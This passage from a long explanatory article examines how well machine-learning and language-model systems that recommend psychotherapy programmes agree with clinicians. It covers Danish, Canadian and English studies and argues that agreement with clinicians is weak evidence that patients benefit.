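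PrISM had its lowest recall, 70%, for social phobia. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble telling social phobia from other anxiety disorders, and they suggest working on the distinction between social phobia and panic disorder in particular. But their matrix shows that PrISM confused social phobia with depression more often. Of the 64 patients treated for social phobia, it assigned 13 to depression and only 5 to panic disorder. Counting mismatches in both directions, it confused depression with social phobia 22 times, depression with panic disorder 18 times, and panic disorder with social phobia 13 times. Depression was involved in 40 of the 60 mismatches, so choosing whether to treat low mood or anxiety seems to be harder for this model than telling anxiety disorders apart.

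The paper makes these errors look smaller than they are by reporting the 13 social phobia patients as a share of all 267 patients (4.9%) rather than of the patients with social phobia (20%).

### Why the AUC looks better

Both papers also report the AUC. For the panic programme, this is the probability that the model assigns a higher panic probability to a randomly chosen patient who received panic treatment than to a randomly chosen patient who received another treatment. PrISM's AUC was 0.93 for depression, 0.92 for panic disorder, 0.91 for social phobia and 0.98 for specific phobia. Maekawa and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.85 for the network, weighted by the number of patients in each programme.

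They call an AUC of 0.85 promising for a problem with four possible answers "and hence a chance level of 0.25", but the chance level for an AUC is 0.5. A model that scores patients at random has an AUC of 0.5 however many programmes there are, because a patient in the class is as likely to score below a patient outside it as above. The 0.25 is the expected accuracy of picking among four programmes at random. An AUC of 0.85 is therefore 70% of the way from chance to perfect, rather than the 80% implied by a chance level of 0.25.

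A model can have an AUC above 0.9 and still make the wrong first suggestion for nearly a quarter of patients, because the AUC measures only whether patients who received a programme tend to score higher for it than patients who did not. A psychologist has to choose among four programmes for a single patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives every panic patient 45% for depression and 40% for panic disorder, and gives everybody else 10% for panic disorder. Its AUC for panic disorder is 1, the highest possible, yet it never suggests the panic programme to anyone who received it. Agreement and recall are closer to what a clinician would notice in use.

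### Simpler rivals

Always naming one treatment is a very low bar, and Maekawa and colleagues also set a higher one. They compared the network with naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each variable as separate evidence for a treatment and ignores how the variables combine, and with a set of fixed rules that learns nothing from the data. Besides the AUC, they used the F1-score, which combines precision and recall:

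F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are. The network's weighted average on the test patients was 0.66.

Naive Bayes had a slightly better AUC than the network on those patients and a slightly worse F1-score. The fixed rules had a slightly lower AUC and a worse F1-score. Maekawa and colleagues prefer the network mainly because it is easier to explain, with four variables compared with sixteen for naive Bayes and seven for the rules. That is a fair reason, but the comparison suggests that a psychologist could approximate much of what the network has learned with a few thresholds.

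The psychologist's revision of the network made a larger difference than the choice between the network and naive Bayes. The network that the algorithm built alone had an AUC of 0.80 and an F1-score of 0.57, and it matched the clinic for 96 of the 162 patients, 13 fewer than the revised network. The researchers also repeatedly split the training data into seven parts and tested each version on the part left out. Across 140 such tests, the revision raised the average AUC from 0.79 to 0.86, so the improvement was probably not due to chance in which patients they had held back.

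Kelly and colleagues compare two ways of regularising PrISM but do not compare it with a simpler method, so it is hard to say how much of its agreement with clinicians depends on its design.

### Why the two models can't be ranked

| | Bayesian network | PrISM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test | 162 | 267 |
| Agreement (95% interval) | 67.3% (60–74%) | 77.5% (72–82%) |
| Always naming panic disorder | 34.6% | 33.7% |
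| Cohen's kappa (95% interval) | 0.53 (0.43–0.64) | 0.68 (0.61–0.75) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| AUC | 0.85 (average) | 0.91–0.98 (by programme) |

PrISM has the better figure in every comparable row, but the researchers tested the models on different sets of patients. They split nearly the same records in two different ways, so many of the patients in one model's test set were probably in the other's training set. The intervals in the table account only for chance differences in which patients were in the test set. Training on a different selection of records would change the results further.

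PrISM also used more information than the network. Its 91 inputs include earlier diagnoses and the treatment that the patient applied for, which the psychologists could also see but the network does not receive. The ten-point gap could therefore come from the extra information, from the method or partly from chance. Separating these explanations would require training both models on the same inputs from the same patients, then testing them on the same set of new patients.

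Neither model has been tested on patients from another clinic. Both test sets are random samples from the same clinic and three-year period as the training data, and such patients are the easiest new cases for a model. Kelly and colleagues expect similar performance among people who apply to Internetpsykiatrien but say they cannot guarantee it in another country or setting. Because retraining takes few resources, they propose that other services train the model on their own records and that every service retrain it periodically as its patients change. But a retrained model would learn the new clinic's habits, and its agreement with clinicians there would need to be tested separately.

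*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health*, a 2026 systematic review, found that researchers mostly evaluate these models on past clinical records and that few studies report testing them on outside data or new patients.

### Other systems compared with clinicians

*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2025), from a hospital clinic in Kingston, Canada, is the study most similar to the Danish tests. It evaluated a commercial system that reads a patient's own account of their problems and questionnaires on depression, anxiety and suicide risk, then recommends an online therapy programme and an intensity of care. A psychiatrist reviewed the same material for 101 patients and decided before seeing the system's suggestions. At least one author is affiliated with the company behind the system.

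The system and the psychiatrist chose the same programme for 72 of the 101 patients (71.3%, with an interval from about 62% to 79%). They also agreed on the intensity of care for 72 patients, but not necessarily the same 72. Both choices may have matched for as few as 43 patients, although the paper's abstract suggests they did for 71%.

Agreement on intensity varied with severity. The system matched the psychiatrist on 23 of 29 mild cases and 43 of 51 moderate ones, but on only 3 of the 18 that the psychiatrist rated severe. It rated 12 of those 18 as moderate. Overall agreement was 71%, but this average obscures the poor result for severe cases, and rating every patient as moderate would have scored 50%. The system also chose the wrong programme for all four patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, assigning three of them to dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with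 very intense emotions.

In the Canadian comparison, the psychiatrist had no interview or case conference to draw on, so information the system lacked cannot explain the mismatches as it can in Denmark. In a preliminary analysis, Stephenson and colleagues found that the system was right more than 90% of the time when it gave its first suggestion a probability above 40%, which happened in 65% of cases. If that analysis covers the same 101 patients and the choice of programme, agreement on the remaining 35% was at most about 36%. A clinic might do well to ignore the system's suggestions for those patients.

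An independent judgement like that psychiatrist's will be harder to get from a Swedish primary care trial, whose protocol is *Evaluation of Primary Care Behavioral Health (PCBH) with guided self-help CBT*. Its decision aid uses points and no machine learning. Patients read ten short descriptions of problems, such as depression, panic attacks or a difficult life situation. As *Details on the decision-support algorithm and its use* sets out, the score for each problem is

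(how well it fits, 0–4) × (how important it is to address, 1–4) + 15 if the patient ranks it first + 10 if the patient ranks it second + 10 if the related questionnaire is above its cut-off

The maximum score is 51, which a problem can reach only if the patient names it both first and second. If John said that the description of panic attacks fitted completely and was very important, ranked it first and scored above the cut-off, panic disorder would get 16 + 15 + 10 = 41 points. Depression might get 9 + 10 + 10 = 29. The patient's ratings and rankings supply up to 41 of the 51 points, so the score is closer to an organised record of what the patient wants than to a prediction of what a clinician would do.

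The trial has not yet produced an agreement figure. The researchers plan to compare the algorithm's results with clinicians' assessments of who is suitable for guided self-help. But under the protocol, the clinicians who offer self-help are to use the algorithm's output when they decide what to ask about in the diagnostic interview. Any agreement will therefore be partly due to the algorithm's influence on the clinicians.

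The highest published figure, 93%, is for Limbic Access, a chatbot through which people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, but it concerns diagnosis rather than choice of treatment. Limbic's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* (2024) counts the model as accurate if the patient's diagnosis was among its first two suggestions, out of eight categories. The company reports 93.5% on historical data, 94.2% in a prospective test and 92.47% in live use, with more than 20,000 patients in all. The suggestions are used to decide which extra anxiety questionnaires a patient should fill in before the assessment. Counting two suggestions makes sense for that purpose, because an unnecessary questionnaire takes the patient only a few minutes.

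Limbic's 93% concerns diagnosis, not treatment, so it is not comparable with PrISM's 77.5%. The Danish network's result would be 90.1% instead of 67.3% if it were counted the way Limbic's was. Judging Limbic's figure also requires knowing how common the two most frequent diagnoses are, because a model that always named those two might already score well.

The chatbot gives clinicians a report on each patient, with the level of risk followed by the likely primary and secondary problems, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Limbic's own researchers. The researchers did not measure whether these reports made assessments more accurate. NICE, which evaluates technologies for England's health service, left the suggested problem labels out of its assessment of the chatbot, according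 to its *Information about the technologies*. In its *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies*, NICE asks for more data on how accurate such labels are against a "gold standard".

### Language models

General-purpose language models can also recommend a therapy without being trained on a clinic's records. Researchers have mostly tested them on written cases. In January 2025, *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health* compared several models with mental health professionals on diagnosis, recommended treatment and expected outcome. All the models correctly diagnosed every case of depression and social phobia, while the professionals were right about depression 95% of the time. ChatGPT-4, now several generations old, recognised early schizophrenia only 55% of the time, while the others in the comparison did so at least 95% of the time. But a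 case written to illustrate social phobia has one intended answer and is much easier to diagnose than a real applicant with panic attacks and low mood.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a far larger and more recent audit, covered 41 language models and 35,055 open-ended answers. For a typical condition, the psychotherapy the models recommended most often appeared in 84% of answers, and seven psychotherapies each appeared in at least 5%. These figures show considerable consistency among the models but don't measure their agreement with clinicians.

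The answers also listed an average of about 14 interventions each (494,328 in total), including drugs and other measures as well as psychotherapies. If researchers counted a match whenever the clinician's choice appeared anywhere in such a list, a language model could easily outscore PrISM without helping anyone to choose. A fair comparison would require the model to name one programme for each of the clinic's real patients, using the same information that PrISM receives.

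## Why is agreement with clinicians weak evidence of benefit?

Agreement with clinicians and benefit to patients depend on different quantities. For a patient whose answers are x, a clinician-choice model estimates

P(T = t | X = x)

which is the probability that clinicians choose treatment t. Benefit depends on

E[Y(t) | X = x]

where Y(t) is how the patient would fare under treatment t, for example 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery, and E stands for the average over patients with the same answers. Picking the better programme for John would mean comparing this average for the panic programme with the average for the depression programme. His own record can show only one of the two outcomes.

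The Danish models did not use even that one outcome. PrISM's weights would be the same whether all 801 of its training patients had recovered or none had. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) calls this kind of learning imitation and points out that its objective leaves out utility, meaning how good or bad the result is for the patient. If a medical community does not know how to treat a disease, a model trained to imitate its clinicians will not learn how to either.

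Clinicians' choices are evidence of benefit only to the extent that clinicians know which treatment will help which patient. They struggle to learn this from experience because they too see each patient's outcome under only one treatment. Even predicting the course of an illness is hard. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, groups of psychiatrists predicted which patients would go into remission, and their agreement with one another ranged from 0.08 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. John has a different condition, but choosing between treatments is even harder because it requires two such predictions, one for each treatment.

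### An example with 200 patients

Suppose 200 patients can each have treatment A or treatment B. In one group of 100, 60% would recover with A and 40% with B. In the other group, 40% would recover with A and 60% with B. Clinicians cannot tell the groups apart, so they give A to 80% of each group and B to the rest. This leads to 56 recoveries in the first group (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4) and 44 in the second (80 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6), for a total of 100. The table compares three models with these clinicians.

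| Who chooses | Agreement with clinicians | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 100 |
| Model that always suggests A | 80% | 100 |
| Model that always suggests the better treatment | 50% | 120 |
| Model that always suggests the worse treatment | 50% | 80 |

The model with the highest agreement achieves no more than the clinicians already do. The best and worst models have the same agreement, although the best leads to 40 more recoveries. Correcting for chance does not distinguish the models either, because Cohen's kappa is zero for all three.

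Real clinicians probably do better than clinicians whose choices have nothing to do with which treatment suits the patient, but finding out how much better requires data on patient outcomes. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025), a framework for building models that recommend treatments, treats copying clinicians as one policy among several. It estimates how patients would fare under that policy and under others, such as assigning treatments at random or giving everybody the same one. These estimates may show that copying is a good policy, and they would then give a developer reason to build on it.

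### How often clinicians agree with one another

A model can agree with clinicians as a group only as far as they agree with each other. The best-known test of clinicians' agreement on psychiatric diagnoses is *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), which tried out the criteria for a new edition of the American diagnostic manual at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The researchers did not exclude patients who had several disorders or an unclear presentation.

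| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) |

Kappa can be converted into the probability that a second clinician repeats the first one's diagnosis. If a share p of patients have the diagnosis, that probability is p + κ(1 − p). At the Houston site, 36% of patients had major depression and kappa was 0.25, so a second clinician would repeat a diagnosis of major depression 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64). For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same site, the figure is 82%.

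Internetpsykiatrien's psychologists may well agree with each other more often than the clinicians in the field trials did, because they use a structured interview and take unclear cases to a conference. The field trials' researchers expected lower agreement than in earlier trials, which had used structured interviews with carefully selected patients. The field trials also measured agreement on diagnosis, and two clinicians who agree on a diagnosis can still choose different treatments.

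Studies of treatment decisions are fewer, and some of their results are worse. In *Clinician Reliability and Accuracy in Judging Appropriate Level of Care*, Bickman, Karver and Schut (1997) gave 18 clinicians the profiles of 47 children and adolescents, each with 48 pieces of information. The clinicians had been trained in their agency's guidelines for deciding how intensive a patient's care should be. Their agreement with one another was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07), as was their agreement with the children's actual placements (kappa = 0.09). Choosing a level of care for a child is quite different from choosing a therapy for an adult, but the study shows that written guidelines and detailed information do not guarantee agreement.

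In a case like John's, one thing clinicians have to judge is whether a second disorder will interfere with treating the first. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Decision Tool Anxiety Disorders* tested a checklist for finding patients who need highly specialised care. Raters agreed in 92% of 87 cases on whether earlier specialised treatment had failed, which is mostly a matter of fact. They agreed in only 72% on whether another psychiatric disorder would interfere with treatment. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.84 on the first question and 0.43 on the second.

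Recommendations also depend on the clinician's profession. For one written case of depression, 86% of general practitioners, 53% of psychologists and 49% of psychiatrists recommended seeing a counsellor, according to *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*. Members of the same profession can also disagree. In *Is ageism among prescribers an influential factor in the management of depression*, about 55% of the 57 family physicians and geriatricians agreed with starting psychotherapy for an older patient with depression, and 15% had no opinion.

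Guidelines usually rank treatments in tiers by the strength of the research behind them. *Trans-diagnostic determinants of psychotherapeutic treatment response* notes that guidelines do not explain how to choose within a tier, or how much weight to give a patient's preference when it conflicts with the first-line recommendation.

Neither Danish team measured how often two of the clinic's psychologists would choose the same programme for the same applicant. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 77.5% agreement is close to the best any model could do. It would also not be impressive if PrISM turned out to agree with the psychologists more often than they agree with one another, because a model can do this just by always suggesting the more popular programme. Suppose psychologists send 75% of one kind of patient to the panic programme and 25% to the depression programme, with no pattern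 in who goes where. Two psychologists would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of these patients, while a model that always suggested the panic programme would agree with a psychologist on 75%.

The same 75% could also arise if three-quarters of the psychologists always chose the panic programme for such patients and the rest always chose the other. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) raises this problem for cancer records, which pool the decisions of doctors who may each follow a different, defensible policy. To separate the policies, researchers would have to compare how different clinicians treat similar patients, allowing for some clinicians seeing more difficult patients than others. If the psychologists all waver, John's case is a hard one, but if each follows a fixed policy, his treatment depends on who interviews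 him.

### Shared information

When two doctors examine a patient independently and reach the same conclusion, each has some reason to be more confident. PrISM and the psychologists are not independent, because the psychologists read the same questionnaires before choosing a treatment. A misleading questionnaire can therefore lead both to the wrong choice.

John's tiredness could be an example. The PHQ-9 counts tiredness, poor sleep and trouble concentrating as symptoms of depression. Suppose that his panic attacks wake him at night, and the lack of sleep makes him tired and makes it hard to concentrate. His PHQ-9 total would rise, and both the psychologist and the model might wrongly lean towards the depression programme as a result. The psychologist could at least discover the mistake by asking John what wakes him.

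Current psychiatric medication, one of PrISM's inputs, reflects an earlier doctor's judgement, just as a previous diagnosis does. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* how well models can predict from such traces of doctors' judgement. Their models used only demographic and administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, including first-day charges, and predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published models that used the full medical record. First-day charges reflect which tests and treatments the doctors ordered, and therefore partly what they already feared. A model can score well by picking up these signs without giving the doctors any new information.

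### Patients with two reasonable options

Agreement counts every mismatch with the clinician as an error, even when either choice was defensible. In case 5 of Maekawa and colleagues' paper, the clinic treated a patient with severe depression and moderate panic symptoms for panic disorder, though treating the depression was also defensible. The network gave depression 74%, panic disorder 22% and social phobia 4%. These percentages fit a group of 27 earlier patients, of whom 20 had been treated for depression, six for panic disorder and one for social phobia. The clinic had therefore apparently made the less common choice for several similar patients.

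The patient in case 7 may have preferred phobia treatment to the panic programme. Maekawa and colleagues consider this a good use for a ranked list. The clinician could present both options to the patient, who might answer that the phobia interferes more with daily life than the panic does.

In case 8, the clinic treated the patient for panic disorder, although the network strongly suggested a specific phobia. This disagreement is harder to excuse as a matter of preference. The researchers describe the patient's pattern of answers as characteristic of people who come to the clinic with a specific phobia. They attribute the network's second-place ranking of panic disorder to a slightly raised agoraphobia score. This cannot be right, because the finished network does not use that score. The 16% it gave to panic disorder is consistent with the share of panic disorder among earlier patients with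 the same four values, six out of 37. If the psychologist chose the panic programme because of the agoraphobia score, the psychologist used information that the network did not.

The three cases count equally against the network, although its choice looks defensible in the first, and it seems to have lacked information about a preference in the second and clinical information in the third. Maekawa and colleagues do not report how any of these patients fared, so the clinic's choice may have been wrong for one or more of them. Some of the 109 patients for whom the network and the clinic agreed might also have done better in another programme.

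### Preferences and available programmes

The treatment recorded for a client may reflect the client's choice more than the clinician's. *Mood and Global Symptom Changes among Psychotherapy Clients with Depressive Personality* describes a clinic where new clients heard about CBT and psychodynamic therapy at intake and chose between them. A psychologist decided only for clients who had no preference. A model trained on these records to predict clinicians' choices would mostly learn to predict what clients wanted, which the clinic can find out more reliably by asking them.

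A patient's wishes are a good reason for choosing a treatment, but only for that patient. If most earlier patients with John's answers asked for help with panic, a model may suggest the panic programme to him even though he cares more about getting back to his woodworking.

Labels also depend on what a clinic offers. Internetpsykiatrien has no programme for generalised anxiety disorder, in which a person worries constantly about many things. An applicant with this disorder and occasional panic attacks might enter the panic programme because it is the closest one available. The model would then learn to assign people with similar answers to the panic programme.

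Waiting times can have a similar effect. Suppose an English service has a six-month wait for CBT and a two-week wait for counselling. Clinicians and patients might sensibly choose counselling more often than they otherwise would. If the service then hired more CBT therapists, a model trained on the old records would keep suggesting counselling, and its agreement with past decisions would at first look excellent.

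### Unequal treatment in the records

If clinicians offer different treatments to people with the same symptoms because of their social position, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, a literature review, cites work by Dumesnil and colleagues in which French physicians treating depression tended to combine psychotherapy with medication for upper-class workers but to give lower-class workers medication alone. This evidence concerns occupation in one country and does not show whether similar differences exist by ethnicity, or among psychologists choosing between four internet programmes.

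A model can widen such a difference. Suppose 100 office workers and 100 manual workers have the same symptoms, and physicians offer psychotherapy to 70 of the office workers and 30 of the manual workers. A model that recommends the most common choice for each occupation will recommend psychotherapy for all the office workers and none of the manual workers. Its recommendations match the physicians' choices for 70% of patients in both groups, so a fairness check that compared agreement between the groups would not detect the wider difference.

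Removing occupation from the inputs may not solve the problem, because other inputs can stand in for it. PrISM's inputs, for example, include each patient's education and source of income. Kelly and colleagues propose retraining PrISM on local data, which would make it "sensitive to regional sociodemographics". That could improve its agreement with local clinicians, but if those clinicians treat social groups unequally, part of the improvement would come from reproducing that unequal treatment.

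The Danish network offers some reassurance, since its search linked none of the six background variables to the programme. But the search also missed an obvious direct link between panic scores and treatment, which the psychologist later added, so it could have missed a weak link between social background and treatment. The variables did not include ethnicity. The records also contain only people the clinic had accepted, so they would not show whether applicants from some groups were more likely to give up or be refused.

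Software does not have to inherit these patterns from a clinic. The same review reports an experiment in which the older models ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 suggested treatments for written cases of depression, with no significant difference between blue-collar and white-collar workers. This does not prove that there was no difference, but it suggests that developers should test for one directly by changing only the patient's occupation and checking whether the recommendation changes.

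### When a model of clinicians can do better than the clinicians

A model that copies a clinician's judgements may still be more accurate than the clinician. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients from their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The psychologists had tried to tell patients with psychosis from patients with neurosis, an older term covering anxiety and milder forms of depression. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then measured how strongly the ratings and the weighted sums each correlated with those diagnoses.

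| Who judges | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Simple formula derived from actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

Goldberg's models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied in 25 of 29 cases. When he fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. He attributed the models' advantage to the random error that boredom, fatigue and distraction add to a psychologist's ratings.

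He also worked out when the copy wins:

model's accuracy − psychologist's accuracy = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

G measures how well the psychologist's weights match the best possible weights. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum can predict the true diagnosis, and Rₛ how well one can predict the psychologist's ratings. C measures any valid insight the psychologist has that no weighted sum captures. The first term is the accuracy the model gains by being consistent, which for the typical psychologist was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.07. The second is the accuracy it loses by ignoring that insight, which was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists had already removed most of the random error, so modelling the average gained less than it lost, and the model was slightly less accurate than the average itself.

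In the example of the 200 patients, making clinicians' choices more consistent helps only if their usual choice is the better treatment. If clinicians usually recognise which treatment suits a patient and give the better one to 80% of each half, 112 patients recover. A model that learns their usual choice gives everyone the better treatment, and 120 recover. If the clinicians share a misconception and give the worse treatment to 80% of each half, 88 patients recover. The model then gives everyone the worse treatment, including the patients for whom clinicians happened to choose the better one, and only 80 recover. In both situations, the model's agreement with the clinicians is 80% and its kappa is 0.6.

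Goldberg's result therefore supports a clinician-choice model if the clinicians' usual choice is right and their departures from it are mostly noise. The second condition is doubtful in Denmark. Goldberg's psychologists and the models of their judgments had the same 11 scores, whereas the psychologists at Internetpsykiatrien also read the applicant's own words and interview the applicant. If one of them departs from the usual choice because the panic attacks began before the low mood, a model that treats this exception as noise loses useful information. Goldberg's result supports a clinician-choice model more strongly when a person sorts applicants by questionnaire scores alone.

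The gain was also modest. Copying a psychologist raised the correlation by 0.03, while the formula based on actual diagnoses exceeded the typical psychologist's correlation by 0.16. Goldberg proposed his method only for situations where the true answers are unavailable. A clinic that measures symptoms after treatment has at least part of the answer for every patient who completes the questionnaires, so it has less reason to rely on a model that copies clinicians.

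### Agreement as a safety check

Low agreement can be a warning. If a model kept suggesting the depression programme to people with a fear of flying and no low mood, comparing its suggestions with past decisions would reveal the fault before any patient was affected. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* accepts that some imitation matters in medicine, because departing from standard practice can cause problems. That reasoning assumes standard practice is reasonably safe, which is easier to defend when choosing among established forms of CBT than for a condition that nobody knows how to treat.

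High agreement is much less reassuring, because a few serious errors hardly change an average. The severe cases that the Canadian system underrated are an example. At Internetpsykiatrien, the most serious mistake would probably be to start someone who needs urgent help on an internet programme, and neither Danish model makes that decision.

Examining the mismatches is more informative than counting them. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* advises developers to compare patients whose actual care matches the recommendation with those whose care does not, and to estimate how each group would fare. A clinic could also ask several psychologists who have not seen the model's suggestion which programmes they would accept for a given patient. In case 5, they would probably accept both depression and panic treatment. A suggestion that none of them would accept deserves investigation,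 even if it occurs for only one patient in two hundred.

### Agreement before the interview

Agreement with clinicians is the right measure when a model is meant to predict the clinic's own decision. Suppose Internetpsykiatrien wanted to book John's interview with a psychologist who knows the panic programme well. It would need to predict which programme the clinic will probably choose. A wrong prediction would do little harm, provided that the interviewer still asks about the other disorders and feels free to choose another programme. Once the system is in use, however, agreement may rise merely because psychologists follow its suggestions.

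The argument fails when the prediction replaces a step that would have corrected it. If the clinic skipped John's interview because the model made its prediction with 90% confidence, that prediction would determine his treatment, and it would matter again whether the treatment helps.

Shortening the questionnaires could remove useful questions. Maekawa and colleagues suggest analysing single items to find out which matter most for diagnosis, so that applicants have fewer questions to answer. If the analysis uses psychologists' past choices as its standard, a question they ignored will seem unnecessary even if the answer could predict which programme works better. A clinic that dropped the question would also stop collecting the data it needed to discover the mistake.

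## Can a model predict which treatment will help a patient more?

Benefit models learn from patients' outcomes. Researchers have built them mainly for depression and tested them on past patients. Patients who happened to receive the treatment the model would have recommended usually did better than those who did not, but the differences are mostly small and can partly come from how clinicians assigned the treatments.

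### The Personalized Advantage Index

*The Personalized Advantage Index* (DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) set out the method that most of these models use. The index is the difference between a patient's predicted scores under two treatments, and the model recommends the treatment with the better predicted score.

Suppose John is choosing between CBT and counselling in England, and his PHQ-9 score is 15. With invented numbers, a model trained on earlier patients might predict the score at the end of treatment like this:

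after CBT = 2 + 0.4 × starting score + 5 if the patient is out of work

after counselling = 4 + 0.4 × starting score + 1 if the patient is out of work

John is out of work, so the model predicts 13 after CBT (2 + 6 + 5) and 11 after counselling (4 + 6 + 1). His index is 2 points in favour of counselling. If he had a job, the predictions would be 8 after CBT and 10 after counselling, and his index would be 2 points in favour of CBT.

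The starting score adds 6 points to both predictions, so it helps predict how John will fare but doesn't affect the difference between the treatments. DeRubeis and colleagues call this kind of variable prognostic. Employment is prescriptive in this example because its effect depends on the treatment. Only prescriptive variables can change which treatment the model recommends.

The original index came from a randomised trial that compared CBT with paroxetine, an antidepressant, over 16 weeks. DeRubeis and colleagues used the 154 patients who had final scores on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression. Fifty had received CBT and 104 the drug. The model had four prognostic variables (initial severity, chronic depression, age and a test of intellectual functioning) and five prescriptive ones (marital status, employment, stressful life events, personality disorder and earlier courses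 of antidepressants). It predicted the square root of the final score, because the scores themselves were too skewed for ordinary regression:

predicted score after CBT = (a − d)²

predicted score after paroxetine = (a + d)²

Here a combines everything that affects the outcome under both treatments, and d combines everything that depends on the treatment. One patient was 56, unmarried, unemployed and chronically depressed, and had tried two antidepressants before. For this patient, a was 3.96 and d was 0.35, so the model predicted 13.0 after CBT and 18.6 after paroxetine, an index of 5.6 points in favour of CBT.

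The difference between the two squares is 4ad, so a poor general prognosis makes the index larger. A patient with the same d but an a of 2 would have an index of 2.8, just below the three points that DeRubeis and colleagues count as clinically significant. In this version of the method, prognosis affects how strong the recommendation looks but cannot change which treatment the model recommends.

### Patients who happened to get the recommended treatment

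Researchers can't check the index for a single patient, who has only one outcome, but they can check it for a group. DeRubeis and colleagues fitted the model 154 times, leaving out a different patient each time, and used each version to recommend a treatment for the omitted patient. They then compared patients who had been randomly assigned to their recommended treatment with those assigned to the other one.

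Patients who had received the recommended treatment finished 1.78 points lower on the Hamilton scale than those who had not (d = 0.28, 95% interval −0.04 to 0.60). Among the 92 patients with an index of at least three points, the difference was 3.58 points (d = 0.58, 95% interval 0.17 to 1.01). Antidepressants typically reduce scores on this scale by two to three points more than placebo, so for these patients the choice of treatment might matter as much as taking a drug instead of a placebo.

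That is probably too optimistic. The average index was 4.2 points, more than twice the difference the researchers observed in the full sample. DeRubeis and colleagues had also chosen the nine variables because earlier analyses of the same trial had found them predictive, so leaving a patient out when estimating the weights does not remove that patient's influence on the choice of variables.

A second trial gave a similar result. *Precision medicine for long-term depression outcomes using the Personalized Advantage Index approach* applied the index to 151 patients randomised to cognitive therapy or interpersonal psychotherapy, which focuses on a patient's relationships. The variables that predicted which therapy would help a patient more were recent life events and childhood trauma. Patients who had received the therapy the index favoured had lower depression scores at follow-up, but the difference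 was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.23). It was larger among the 60% of patients with the highest index (d = 0.47).

### CBT or counselling

Clinic records cover many more patients than most trials. Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne (2020), in *Targeted Prescription of Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy Versus Person-Centered Counseling for Depression*, used the records of 1,435 people whom one service in northern England had treated for depression, 1,104 with CBT and 331 with counselling. They counted patients as improved if their PHQ-9 score fell by at least six points and ended below 10. By this standard, 39% improved with CBT and 43% with counselling, not a significant difference.

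They trained a separate model for each treatment on 1,085 of these patients. Each model predicted the probability of improvement, and the index was the difference between the two probabilities. They tested the index on the other 350 patients, half from each treatment. They made a recommendation only if a patient's index was more than one standard deviation from the average, which resulted in recommendations of CBT for 48 patients and counselling for 64.

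Of these 112 patients, 64 had received the recommended treatment, and 62.5% of those 64 improved. Among the 48 who had received the other treatment, 41.7% improved. The odds ratio was 2.33, with an interval from 1.09 to 5.02, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no advantage to a very large one.

Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne describe this as evidence that about 30% of patients respond differently to the two treatments, but the 30% follows from the cut-off. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 32% of values are more than one standard deviation from the average, even if the values barely differ.

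A service would also gain less than the 21-point gap suggests, because more than half of these patients had received the recommended treatment without a model's help. If the other 48 had received it and improved at the same rate, 30 of them would have improved instead of 20. That is ten more patients out of the 350 in the test, or about 3%. This gain would still be worth having in a national service, since neither treatment is new and the questionnaires are already in use.

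The recommendations matched the treatments patients had actually received only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.13). Delgadillo and Gonzalez Salas Duhne conclude that the service's shared decision-making led to appropriate prescriptions for only 57% of the patients with a recommendation. They treat the model's recommendations as correct for all of these patients, although its AUC for predicting improvement was only 0.59 to 0.65.

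A much larger analysis in 2022 used records from 15 English services, covering 14,544 patients who had received CBT and 4,725 who had received counselling. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, average final PHQ-9 scores differed by only 0.10 points between the treatments. For the middle half of the test patients, the predicted individual differences were also tiny, ranging from 0.29 points in favour of CBT to 0.53 points in favour of counselling. In the other half, patients who had received the recommended treatment finished 1.78 points lower than those who had not (interval 1.21 to 2.36), and 54% of them recovered reliably, compared with 47%.

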